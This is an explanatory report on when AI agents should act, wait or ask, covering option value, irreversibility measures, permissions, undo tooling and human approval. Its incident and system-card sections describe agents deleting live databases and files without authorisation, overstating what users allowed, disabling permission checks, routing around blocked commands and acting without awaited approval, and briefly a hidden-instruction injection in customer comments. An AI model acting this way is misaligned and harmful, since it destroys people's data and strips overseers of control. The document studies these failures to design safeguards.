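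Another objection is that standard models assume someone can enforce the contract. At present, the supplier is usually a company whose assets a court can reach. In the models of Levin and of Baker and colleagues, the discretionary part of pay doesn't require a court, but each side must value the relationship more than what it could gain by breaking its word. An AI agent powerful enough to take what it wanted would have no such reason to cooperate. One reply is that people would stop delegating to agents that broke their agreements, so most contracts in use would be enforceable. This is reassuring if agents break small agreements first, but much less so if an agent behaves well until the gain from a breach is large.

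For reward hacking, the most serious problem with these models is that they usually assume the principal knows everything the agent might do. In the work by Saig and colleagues, for example, the user knows every model the provider could run and how each would score. But many hacks are actions that nobody had thought of. If the help-page agent finds a trick that makes fakes pass 85 per cent of the time, faking is worth 8.5, more than careful work, and no payment for stopping can solve the problem. Bonuses are just as vulnerable. If careless pages begin to pass 85 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent, the smallest bonus that motivates care rises from 1.25 to 20.

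The theory can't establish whether such a trick exists, but it does show that a company should measure the difference between how often careful and careless work pass. The payment needed to get careful work depends on that difference, and a more capable agent may raise both rates. The company can also use the bad pages it commissions to find loopholes in its terms to help measure the difference, if it counts how many pass and repeats the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

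Even a well-designed contract with the supplier may not cover the company's losses. A stake of 10 may be enough to make care worthwhile for the supplier, but it won't compensate the company if a wrong refund page costs it 10,000.

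## Why actions that cannot be undone call for more caution

A penalty can make up for some of the company's losses, but it can't restore a page that nobody copied. Being unable to undo an action matters more when a proxy guides the agent, because proxies usually need correcting.

Suppose the agent may remove any old help page that no customer has opened in the past 30 days. This rule uses recent visits as a proxy for whether customers need a page, so in June it will allow the agent to remove the page on returning Christmas presents, even though customers will need it in January. If the agent archives the page, the company can restore it when customers complain and extend the period to a year. If the agent deletes the page without keeping a copy, the company can still extend the period, but it can't recover the pages already deleted.

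*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, describes reward design as an iterated game, in which designers can revise a reward after seeing how the agent responds to it. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), explains that correcting the reward is futile if the agent has already made a change that makes the right objective impossible to achieve.

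Being able to undo an action also helps only if someone notices the mistake. The company could easily restore the exceptions to its refund page, but if the readability judge gives the shorter version a high score and nobody reads it closely, the page may stay wrong for months. Reversible work still needs checking, although the check can come later.

### The value of waiting

Economists first analysed this kind of permanent choice in land use. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in a separate article the same year, studied permanent decisions whose uncertain benefits become easier to judge with time. For example, a planner who builds on a valley can't undo it. Preserving the valley this year has an additional value because the planner can still build next year, using whatever they learn in the meantime.

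Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model with two periods. B₁ and B₂ are the benefits in each period, 1 stands for developed land and 0 for preserved land, and θ is what the planner doesn't yet know. Developing now is worth

V(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

and waiting is worth

V(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

where E means the expected value. The maximum is inside the expectation because the planner chooses after learning θ. A planner who ignores the prospect of learning would instead use max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}, which is never larger. The difference is called quasi-option value. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have used the version without learning.

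The same reasoning applies to the old help pages. Suppose deleting them gains the company 10, but there is a 4 per cent chance that customers need them, in which case the company also loses 200. Deleting them now is worth 10 − 0.04 × 200 = 2. If the company can pay 1 to wait and find out whether customers need them, it will delete them only if they don't, which is worth 0.96 × 10 − 1 = 8.6. If it can instead undo a deletion by paying 5 and giving up the gain of 10, deleting them immediately is worth 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 5 = 9.4.

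| Choice | Result if the pages are not needed (96%) | Result if they are needed (4%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete permanently now | 10 | −190 | 2.0 |
| Wait, then decide | 9 | −1 | 8.6 |
| Delete now, restore if needed | 10 | −5 | 9.4 |

The chance of a mistake is the same in the first and third rows, but being able to restore the pages is enough to change the best choice from waiting to acting.

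In the permanent case, an analyst who ignored learning would wrongly recommend deleting the pages now. They would assume that the company will delete the pages next month anyway, so they would value waiting at 2 − 1 = 1. The quasi-option value they overlook is 8.6 − 1 = 7.6.

A second measure, from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's work on investment, is the value of being able to postpone a decision. Fisher's proof that the two measures are equal works only if waiting would be best even without learning, because otherwise some of the terms he cancels do not cancel. Waiting without learning would not be best here, and the second measure is 8.6 − 2 = 6.6. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains that quasi-option value is the value of learning if the planner preserves the land, while the second measure is the net value of preserving it. The company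 should use the second measure because it wants to know how much better waiting is than deleting now.

Waiting is useful only if the company learns something from it. In its discussion of cost-benefit analysis, the OECD treats the opportunity to learn as a third necessary element, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. If the company waits a month and then looks at the same visitor numbers, it has paid 1 and still doesn't know whether anyone will need the Christmas page.

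People seem to take less irreversible positions when they expect more information, as Henry predicted. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) found strong support for this prediction in a laboratory study of investment choices.

### When to ask

Asking a question can sometimes tell an agent what it would otherwise take months to find out. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, concludes that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. By the same reasoning, an agent should ask when it expects the answer to prevent a greater loss than asking would cause.

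Without asking, the agent in the example would delete the pages, since deleting them is worth 2 and keeping them is worth 0. An answer changes that decision only if the pages are needed, in which case it saves 190 (the loss of 200 minus the gain of 10). The expected saving is 0.04 × 190 = 7.6, so a question that costs 1 is well worth asking. If the company can restore the pages for 5, the expected saving is only 0.04 × 5 = 0.2, and the agent should delete them without asking.

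If each question counts as a loss of 1, the agent should ask before permanently deleting the pages when the chance that they are needed exceeds about 0.5 per cent. If the company can undo the deletion, the agent should ask only when that chance exceeds 20 per cent.

Asking can also prevent a missed benefit. If the chance that customers need the pages is 10 per cent, permanent deletion loses 10 on average, so an agent that can't ask should keep them. An answer lets the agent delete them in the 90 per cent of cases where it is safe, which is worth 9 on average. Asking is most valuable when deleting and keeping the pages are equally good. In this example, that happens when the chance is 5 per cent, and an answer is then worth 9.5.

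These figures assume that the person the agent asks answers correctly. If that person recognises only half of the needed pages, the expected saving at 4 per cent falls from 7.6 to 3.8. If they approve every request out of habit, it falls to zero.

The rule must also use the principal's losses instead of the agent's. Suppose the supplier loses at most a stake of 10 when a needed page disappears. Asking a question then saves the supplier 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 on average, which is less than the question costs, although asking would save the company 7.6. Training can create the same conflict if the score penalises questions but not lost pages.

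Even an agent that uses the right losses can underestimate the risk. If it believes the chance is 0.5 per cent when it is really 4 per cent, it expects asking to save only 0.95 and won't ask. A company that doubts its agent's estimates could require a question before every permanent deletion. Some of these questions will be unnecessary, but an outsider can usually check whether a copy exists more easily than whether the agent judged a probability honestly.

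Small risks are sometimes worth asking about together. If each of 100 pages has a 0.2 per cent chance of being needed, asking about one page saves an average of only 0.38, but a single review of the whole list saves an average of 38.

### Measuring what an action rules out

To apply the rule, an agent has to recognise which actions are hard to undo. Researchers began proposing formal measures of how hard an action is to undo several years before companies gave language models access to email and databases. They tested these measures mostly in small simulated worlds.

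Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, γ is a number just below 1, and the maximum is over everything the agent could do. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already in y, lower if y is far away, and 0 if the agent can never get there. As γ approaches 1, it becomes the agent's best chance of ever reaching y. The penalty for an action is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with a baseline.

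Suppose two old pages can each be online or gone. This gives four possible states, all reachable while both pages are online. If the agent deletes one page without a copy, only two states remain reachable, so with γ close to 1 the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. Deleting both raises it to 0.75. If a working backup exists, the penalty is close to zero.

The calculation requires no information about what the pages are for. This makes it general, but deleting the refund page counts as much as deleting a page about a product nobody bought. A real website also has far too many possible states for the agent to consider each one.

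Using the starting state as the baseline creates a further problem, because it penalises the agent for changes that other people make. If the company takes down a page during the job, for example, the agent has a reason to put it back.

A second option is to compare the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. This avoids penalising the agent for other people's changes, but it can encourage the agent to undo its own good work. In one of Krakovna's examples, an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

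The stepwise baseline in the paper's title compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, it stays safe if the agent does nothing, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to put it back. But the baseline also includes any harm the agent has already done. If the agent takes down a needed page, the penalty then gives it no reason to restore the page. The comparison can also miss delayed effects, such as a deletion scheduled for next week, unless it extends far enough into the future.

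Turner's attainable utility preservation replaces the list of states with a set of other goals. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could still do on that goal if it took action a in state s. The agent then maximises its ordinary reward minus a penalty:

R(s, a) − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / ΣQᵢ(s, a₀)

Here a₀ is the baseline action, typically doing nothing, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose the agent could score 10 on each of three other goals after doing nothing. Deleting a page permanently cuts one of those scores to 1, a total change of 9 out of 30, or 0.3. Archiving it cuts that score only to 9.8, a change of less than 0.01. If removing the page earns a reward of 1 and λ is 10, the agent will archive the page but won't delete it.

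The penalty uses the absolute change, so it also discourages gains in ability, such as acquiring an administrator's password. Turner found that the method produced cautious but effective behaviour even when the other goals were random. Many goals depend on the same options, so preserving the ability to pursue random ones often preserves the ability to pursue the right one. However, the tests used simple grid worlds, and it is less clear that random goals would protect something as specific as a list of refund exceptions.

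The method also depends on doing nothing being safe. An agent halfway through moving a customer database might do the most damage by stopping.

Someone also has to choose λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a method that adjusts λ while the agent works and provides a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. That guarantee suits mistakes the company can absorb, such as misfiled pages. It is less suited to disasters, because an agent could limit its errors to one action in a thousand and still delete the whole site with that one action.

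*There Is No Turning Back*, a 2021 paper by Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues, proposes learning from experience which actions can be reversed. They train a neural network to predict which of two moments from an agent's history came first. If its predictions are reliably correct, the change between the two moments probably goes only one way, and if they are no better than chance, the agent can probably move back and forth. The agent can then avoid actions that look irreversible, without anyone having to list states or choose other goals.

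This method depends on what happens in the data. If a log file only grows, its growth will look irreversible, although nobody minds it. A change that people could undo but never have will look permanent. An agent that has never seen a lost database has no examples of that loss to learn from.

All three measures leave out the value of the change. Sending a customer the correct refund terms is as permanent as sending the wrong ones. The measures can help an agent find the actions it may need to ask about, but the agent needs another way to estimate the loss.

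### Whether to delegate the decision

A principal can also ask whether the agent should make the decision at all. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026; first appeared December 2025) argues that the answer depends on the agent's values, the accuracy of its beliefs, and its reach, meaning the acts available to it.

A principal who would let the agent make any decision whatsoever needs what they call total trust, even if the two share the same values. Whenever the principal learns that the agent expects an action to be worth at least some amount, the principal must expect at least that much too. If their values may differ, the principal must also agree with the agent's ranking of every pair of actions once it knows what the agent believes and wants. Few principals could meet these conditions with any agent.

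Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less. An agent with somewhat different values may still be worth using if it knows more or has better options. In one example, Alice and Bob have the same values and beliefs, but Bob can choose from two extra boxes that contain only gains. Alice earns an average of 0.67 per box and Bob 1.9, so Alice does better by letting Bob choose.

Herrmann and colleagues note that reach can also make delegation much worse, as in the deletion example. Suppose the agent recognises half of the needed pages and deletes the rest along with the unneeded ones. If deletion is permanent, its work is worth 9.6 − 0.02 × 190 = 5.8. If the agent can only archive pages, which the company can restore for 5, its work is worth 9.5. An agent with permanent deletion would have to recognise about 98.7 per cent of the needed pages to match that.

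Limiting an agent's reach helps even more when the agent doesn't care about the company's losses. An agent that removes every old page is worth 2 if it deletes them permanently and 9.4 if it archives them. A company may find it much easier to take away the delete command than to improve the agent's values or accuracy.

The paper's scoring rule needs correcting before anyone applies it to permanent actions. It adds up the losses from bad decisions, including missed gains, and subtracts the gains from good actions, so lower scores are better. A missed gain therefore counts twice, once as a loss and once because there is no gain to subtract, while a harmful action counts only once. Suppose there is a 9 per cent chance that the old pages are needed. Always deleting them permanently loses 8 on average, and never deleting them loses nothing. But always deleting scores 8, which is 17.1 in average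 losses minus 9.1 in average gains, while never deleting scores 9.1 for the missed gains, so the agent that always deletes gets the better score.

One of the paper's examples also has the wrong conclusion. A box is equally likely to contain −$400, $25, $100 or $225. Alice would leave it shut, because it is worth −$12.50 on average. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before deciding whether to open it, but he judges outcomes by the square root of their size and charges $50. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should delegate the decision to him. But Bob's choices earn $275 in total over the twelve equally likely cases, or about $23 per case, which is less than his fee. Even if Alice paid him only when he opened the box, she would lose about $2 on average.

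Comparing expected payoffs directly avoids both mistakes, and the general argument that delegation can tolerate some misalignment still holds. But Herrmann and colleagues leave sequences of decisions for future work, so their framework can't be used to determine when an agent should wait, ask or try something it can later undo.

### How reversible, and for how long

The calculations so far treat an action as either permanent or easy to undo, but most actions are somewhere in between. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) observes that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in only one direction. Even if the company restores a page, it can't give back the afternoon a customer spent looking for it. A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, suggests asking how far the effects would fade on their own and how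 far people could reverse them if they tried.

How much caution an action calls for depends on how reliably it can be undone. If the backup always restores the pages, deleting them now is worth 9.4, compared with 8.6 for waiting. If it works only 80 per cent of the time, and the company otherwise suffers the full loss, deleting now is worth about 7.9. The backup has to work at least 89 per cent of the time to justify deleting the pages without asking.

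The cost of a mistake also depends on how long it takes to notice. Suppose restoring a needed page costs the company 5, and each month without it costs another 20. Acting before asking is then better only if the company notices the mistake within a month. A proxy that hides failures can therefore make an action costly to reverse even when the backup is perfect.

Delay can also be irreversible. According to the forum post, waiting often reduces the benefits gradually and sometimes misses an opportunity altogether. If the old refund page promises money that the company no longer pays, some customers will rely on it while the agent waits for an answer. In the deletion example, waiting is worthwhile only if the resulting loss is less than 7.6. An agent that always treats inaction as the safe choice will wait even when the loss is greater.

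Precautions can also be hard to reverse. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) cites Charles Kolstad's observation that a society that invests in pollution control can't immediately recover the investment if it later learns that pollution does little damage.

### When more information favours acting

Expecting to learn more later can be a reason to do less now, though it isn't always. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) compares people who face the same uncertainty but expect to learn different amounts before their next decision. For an all-or-nothing choice that fixes everything afterwards, if it is best to keep the option open when little information is coming, it is still best when more is coming. Similarly, in the paper's example of a planner who can turn farmland into highways but not the reverse, the more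 the planner expects to learn, the less land it is best to pave.

Saving money is different because expecting better information doesn't always lead people to save more, even though they could invest those savings later. The prospect of investing more wisely makes savings more valuable, but it also makes the future look better, so people can afford to spend more now. In Epstein's model, the first effect is stronger if relative risk aversion, a measure of how much someone dislikes proportional risks, is below 1, and the second is stronger if it is above 1.

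For example, suppose an investment next year will either quadruple a person's money or cut it to a quarter, with equal probability, and savings earn nothing before then. Under Epstein's formula without discounting, someone with a risk aversion of 0.5 saves 71.9 per cent of their wealth if they will learn nothing before investing, and 73.8 per cent if they will learn the outcome. With a risk aversion of 2, the share falls from 71.1 to 70.3 per cent, so the prospect of perfect information makes this person slightly less cautious.

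Gollier and colleagues find a similar condition for products that may turn out to be toxic. If scientists will soon know more, society has a reason to wait, because it can reduce use of the products later if necessary. But relying on later adjustments exposes society to more risk, which favors cutting back now. The prospect of better science justifies cutting back earlier only when prudence, the tendency to save more as the future becomes riskier, is more than twice as strong as risk aversion. Gollier and colleagues call the conditions for this quite restrictive but plausible.

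Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, defend the original intuition. They show that some conditions earlier economists considered necessary are only sufficient, so the preference for flexibility can survive when those conditions fail. They accept that Epstein's savings example is a real exception, but attribute it to a strong desire to keep spending steady from one period to the next. They argue that the exception disappears when benefits are simply added across periods, as in ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

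Part of Narain and colleagues' defence depends on how they define flexibility. In another of Epstein's examples, a firm has to choose its machinery before it knows the price of its product, and better information can lead it to buy either more or less. Narain and colleagues measure flexibility by the range of output the firm could still produce. By that measure, better information always moves the firm towards flexibility, even when this means buying more machines now.

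Deleting a page is an all-or-nothing choice, so Epstein's simplest result applies. The prospect of better information later can only strengthen the case for waiting, as long as the disadvantages of waiting don't grow. The ambiguity arises when an agent must choose an amount, such as how much of its budget to spend in the first week of a job. In that case, the prospect of learning more later doesn't by itself show that the agent should spend less now.

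## Permissions, approval and undo in practice

The best choice in the deletion example depended on what the agent may do without asking and how much of that someone can undo. A company can control both. It controls the first through permissions, which Tomašev and colleagues would tie to a task's stakes and reversibility.

### Permissions that depend on reversibility

For routine, low-stakes work that is easy to undo, Tomašev and colleagues would give an agent standing permissions, which it keeps from one job to the next. The agent could qualify by belonging to a known organisation, holding a current safety certificate or having a high enough reputation score. The help-page agent could have standing permission to read the site and write drafts.

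For high-stakes work, the agent would get access only when needed and only until the task ends, in some cases after a person has approved it. These limits matter because an outsider can trick an agent into misusing valid credentials, which security researchers call the confused deputy problem. If a customer's comment contains hidden instructions to delete pages, an agent without permission to delete can't carry them out.

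Permissions can also cover only part of a tool. An agent might be allowed to read certain rows of a database but not change them. If it gives part of its work to a second agent, it should pass on only the permissions that part needs, so a translation agent would receive the text of the help pages but not the login for the site.

These rules don't settle the cases in between. Sending a customer a routine confirmation is irreversible, but little depends on it. Putting up a new refund page is easy to reverse, but a mistake on it could do serious damage. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) therefore rates each action separately for reversibility and for the damage a mistake would do. Its approval gate first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then allows anything on a list of low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. Because the gate checks the forbidden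 list first, if a company forbids permanent deletion and allows any change to a draft, the gate will stop the agent from permanently deleting a draft.

Reversibility also determines what happens after a failure. When a system automatically reassigns a reversible task, Tomašev and colleagues would add waiting periods or rising fees to keep the task from bouncing between barely qualified agents. They rule out automatic reassignment for irreversible, critical tasks. If an agent fails halfway through emailing 10,000 customers, for example, a replacement that starts from the beginning will send thousands of them a second copy.

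When one agent hires another, which hires a third, the company can't be expected to inspect every delegation. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. Compensation can't undo the loss from a permanent step, so the company has good reason to require the agent to stop and ask before taking one.

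### Making actions reversible

The company can often make an action reversible instead of restricting it. Software engineers have several standard ways to do this.

| Technique | How it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The agent prepares the work, and a separate step releases it | Gives no protection after release |
| Dry run | A program lists what a command would change, without changing it | The real run may differ if the data have changed since |
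| Staging copy | The agent works on a separate copy of the site | Doesn't contain actions that reach outside the copy, such as emails to real customers |
| Snapshot | The system saves its state before a change | Restoring it also erases good work done since |
| Delayed deletion | A deleted item stays recoverable for a set period | Can't help with a loss that nobody notices in time |

With delayed deletion, pages have to be kept long enough for someone to notice a mistake. Thirty days wouldn't be enough for the Christmas page, which nobody would miss for months. The saved copy also has to be out of the agent's reach, or one mistake can destroy both the page and its backup.

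None of these techniques can take back information that someone has already read. *Parallax* (2026), a proposed design for safer agents, saves a snapshot before the agent overwrites or deletes a file, changes a configuration or writes to a database. A snapshot can't undo a sent email or a published message, so the design calls for human approval of irreversible actions outside the system. *Revisable by Design* (2026) similarly distinguishes an agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which it can restore only in part. If the agent sends a customer's address to the wrong person, that person still has the address after it is erased from the agent's context.

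A further action, such as cancelling an order, can reverse some effects on other companies' services. *Planarian* (2026), a system for running agents, saves the local files and programs, and records such a compensating action for each change the agent makes to a remote service. To undo the agent's changes, it restores the local state and runs the compensating actions.

Compensating actions usually have to run in reverse order. Suppose the agent publishes a new refund page, redirects the old address to it and then takes down the old page. To undo this safely, the system should put the old page back, cancel the redirect and remove the new page last. If it removed the new page first, the redirect would send customers to an error message. A compensating action can also fall short of a real undo. For example, sending a correction doesn't unsend the original email.

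Planarian let users recover from mistakes while adding only 3 per cent to running costs. Agents can also use it to try several approaches from the same starting point. This improved the quality of their work by up to 15 times, though we can't infer the typical gain from this best case. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context together with its files and keeps a record of the failed attempt. If it restored only the files, the agent might believe it had already made a change that the rollback removed. Without the record, the agent might repeat the same mistake.

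Undo is still rare in research systems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a way to roll anything back in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer could undo an outside effect such as a payment or a deletion.

### How often agents do damage

In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports how often its models caused unwanted outcomes in simulated office work, with and without a confirmation policy. The policy consists of instructions about when the agent must pause for the user's approval, for example before a purchase. The table gives the percentages for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

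| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data leak | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Destructive actions were much rarer than the other outcomes listed, and the policy eliminated them for Sol. Most of the remaining harm was the kind a backup can't repair, such as leaks and messages to outsiders. The policy made almost no difference to Astra's leaks, possibly because an agent that doesn't realise it is disclosing something has no reason to pause. OpenAI deliberately made these tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files, so the percentages aren't estimates of how often these outcomes occur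 in ordinary work.

In a second test, closer to ordinary work, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past use and simulated how each model would have continued them. A monitoring model flagged 34 of Astra's responses, or 0.063 per cent, for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. It flagged 73 of Sol's. At Astra's rate, a firm that ran 10,000 such tasks a day would see about six of these incidents a day, though not all would be destructive.

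In one flagged case, the user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing tests. Astra gave the helper every available permission on the connected services and turned off approval for individual actions. The helper therefore had more access than the job required, and running it every hour increased the risk.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes similar behaviour. The company's monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very occasionally, the model started other agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. That figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's because the two companies count different units and use different monitors.

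A new model can be more or less careful than the one it replaces. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7, but OpenAI found GPT-5.6 more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. A company should therefore review its agent's permissions when the supplier changes the model.

### What users report

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts on GitHub, Hacker News and LessWrong. A language model sorted the reports into overlapping categories. The model labelled 622 reports (17.2 per cent) as destructive actions and 217 as reward hacking. The largest category was overeagerness, with 1,566 reports.

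The model also rated the reports by severity. It rated 1,468 as negligible, 1,373 as minor (recoverable loss), 618 as hard to recover from, and 121 as severe (irreversible or critical harm). These counts cover the whole collection, so they don't show how many of the 622 destructive actions were permanent.

Nobody has verified the incidents, and they come only from people who chose to post them. A user is more likely to write about an agent that wiped a disk than about one that did its job, and a company that lost customer data may prefer to keep quiet. The collection therefore can't show how often agents fail, or reliably show the ratio of serious incidents to trivial ones. The published figures include only reports that the labelling model classified with at least 90 per cent confidence, but some of those labels may still be wrong. The collection is better evidence of the range of things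 that go wrong outside laboratories. It also suggests that much of the trouble comes from agents doing more than anyone asked, which better scoring alone may not fix.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a coding agent running in Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds. The agent was working in a staging environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It searched an unrelated file, found an access token with broad permissions, and used it to delete a storage volume containing live data at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

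In the published chat log, the agent admitted that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. It told the user "you never asked me to delete anything" and quoted a rule in its instructions against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour isn't reliable evidence of why it acted, but the log shows that the agent carried out the deletion even though the rule was in its instructions.

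A staging copy protects live data only if the agent can't get credentials that work outside it. A token limited to staging would have made the same wrong guess harmless. An approval request might not have helped, because a request to delete a staging volume would have contained the same mistake. The reviewer would have needed to see which data the command would actually delete.

A series of deletions by GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 provides similar evidence. According to *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), Matt Shumer, the head of OthersideAI, reported that Sol had wiped nearly every file on his Mac during a clean-up, and the developer Bruno Lemos lost a live database when it ran "destructive integration tests". All the reported cases occurred in a mode that gave the agent full access, without a sandbox (a restricted area that limits what the agent can reach). A sandbox would plausibly have prevented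 this kind of damage, though the reports aren't a controlled comparison because they don't show how many people used each mode.

### Training agents to stop

Developers also try to make models more willing to stop. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Anthropic's constitution, from January 2026, leaves more to judgement, but says that when aims conflict, Claude should generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight over its other aims, including helpfulness.

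In both documents, leaving people in control matters more than finishing the job. Microsoft's rule about failing a task has the advantage of being precise, while Anthropic's approach depends on the agent recognising that an action would undermine oversight. Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training at the time of publication, so there is no evidence of how well models would follow it.

To prevent permanent damage, the agent has to pause before it acts. Being willing to stop when told is not enough, because nobody can give the order within nine seconds. The agent also has to accept a refusal, and in OpenAI's tests, how often the models did so depended on the source of the refusal. When a second model blocked a command as unsafe, Sol tried to get around the block 5 per cent of the time and Astra never did. When the environment gave a warning, such as "access denied", Sol looked for another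 route 64 per cent of the time and Astra 19 per cent.

Some of this persistence is deliberate. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, explains that developers design agents to look for another way after a user denies permission. This is useful if the agent can finish the job without a sensitive file, but it is a problem if the user objected to the purpose and not just the method. A company that refuses to let an agent delete a web page should therefore state that the page must stay online, because an agent told only not to run a particular command may use a different one.

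An agent may also ask for permission and then act without waiting for an answer. In simulated cybersecurity exercises that the UK's AI Security Institute ran for OpenAI's system card, Astra often asked permission for certain actions (81 per cent), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27 per cent). In some cases its reasoning showed that it knew the messages were automated. The software should treat silence as a refusal rather than let the agent decide what counts as an answer.

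### When people approve without reading

Asking for approval works only if someone considers the request, and research on older software suggests people may not. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites studies in which few users paid attention to or understood the permissions an app requested during installation, and people accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate.

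AI agents make the problem worse because they can produce hundreds of requests in a session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request didn't give enough information to judge the action. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. A long record of approvals may therefore mean that the user was tired rather than that they trusted the agent.

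Even a careful reader can miss a danger that arises only when requests are combined. The company might approve moving the old pages to an archive, and later approve emptying the archive to save space. Each request looks reasonable, but the two actions together permanently delete the pages.

The usual reply is that agents should ask rarely, and only about steps that are high-stakes and can't be undone. If the head of support has 30 minutes a day for approvals, 300 requests leave six seconds for each, while six requests leave five minutes. Restricting what the agent can access makes many requests unnecessary without reducing protection. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatic approval inside a sandbox reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84 per cent. The same reduction would turn 300 requests into 48, with about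 37 seconds for each, so the company would still have to be more selective about which of the remaining steps need approval.

But fewer requests don't guarantee that people examine them more closely. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a design in which people wrote standing rules about what an agent could do and when it had to ask. These users saw fewer requests for actions that went too far than people using two other designs, but approved a larger share of them. Of the 148 such actions that ran, users had approved 133, and 15 ran automatically. This may be partly because they saw only requests they had earlier chosen to review. But their approval rate was also the highest for each of the same seven actions, so a different mix of requests can't fully explain the result.

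The content of an approval request may therefore matter as much as how often requests appear. *POLAR* (2026) works out how to undo an action and shows the user the steps before approval. A reviewer can then spend more time on a request with no recovery steps than on one that lists "restore from the archive." Tomašev and colleagues propose making approval harder when the stakes or uncertainty are high, for example by asking the reviewer to give a reason, and letting routine steps through without interruption.

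A second model can also review the requests. OpenAI's product page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that extra confirmation and automated review further reduced unintended outcomes in OpenAI's own tests. Automated review demands less of the user's attention, but *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that users of commercial agents often have little or no control over the reviewer. The company with the help pages should at least not let a reviewing model approve permanent deletions, since it may miss the same problems the agent does.

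### The help-page job, step by step

Suppose the site has 200 old pages. If the agent had to ask before writing, publishing and archiving each one, the head of support would receive 600 requests. Under the plan below, the head of support makes four decisions, and the other steps either have a reliable check or are easy to reverse.

| Action | Check | Reversibility | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
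| Write a draft | Programs test the links and look for missing content | Full | Agent |
| Settle the tone | Head of support reads three sample pages | Full until publication | Head of support |
| Publish an ordinary page | The page meets its terms, and a program has restored the old version as a test | The page can go back, but some customers may have read a mistake | Agent |
| Publish the refund page | Policy expert compares all forty exceptions, and fifty customers take the reading test | The page can go back, but customers may already have relied on it | Head of support |
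| Archive an old page | A program confirms that the replacement works and the archived copy opens | Full while the archive exists | Agent |
| Email customers about the new pages | Policy expert reads the text, and staff receive a trial copy | None | Head of support |
| Permanently delete archived pages | A full year of visitor data and one review of the whole list | None | Head of support, using a login the agent doesn't have |

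The company has to keep the archive for at least a year, so that it has been through one January before it decides about the Christmas page. Storing 200 pages costs very little, so it may never need to delete them.
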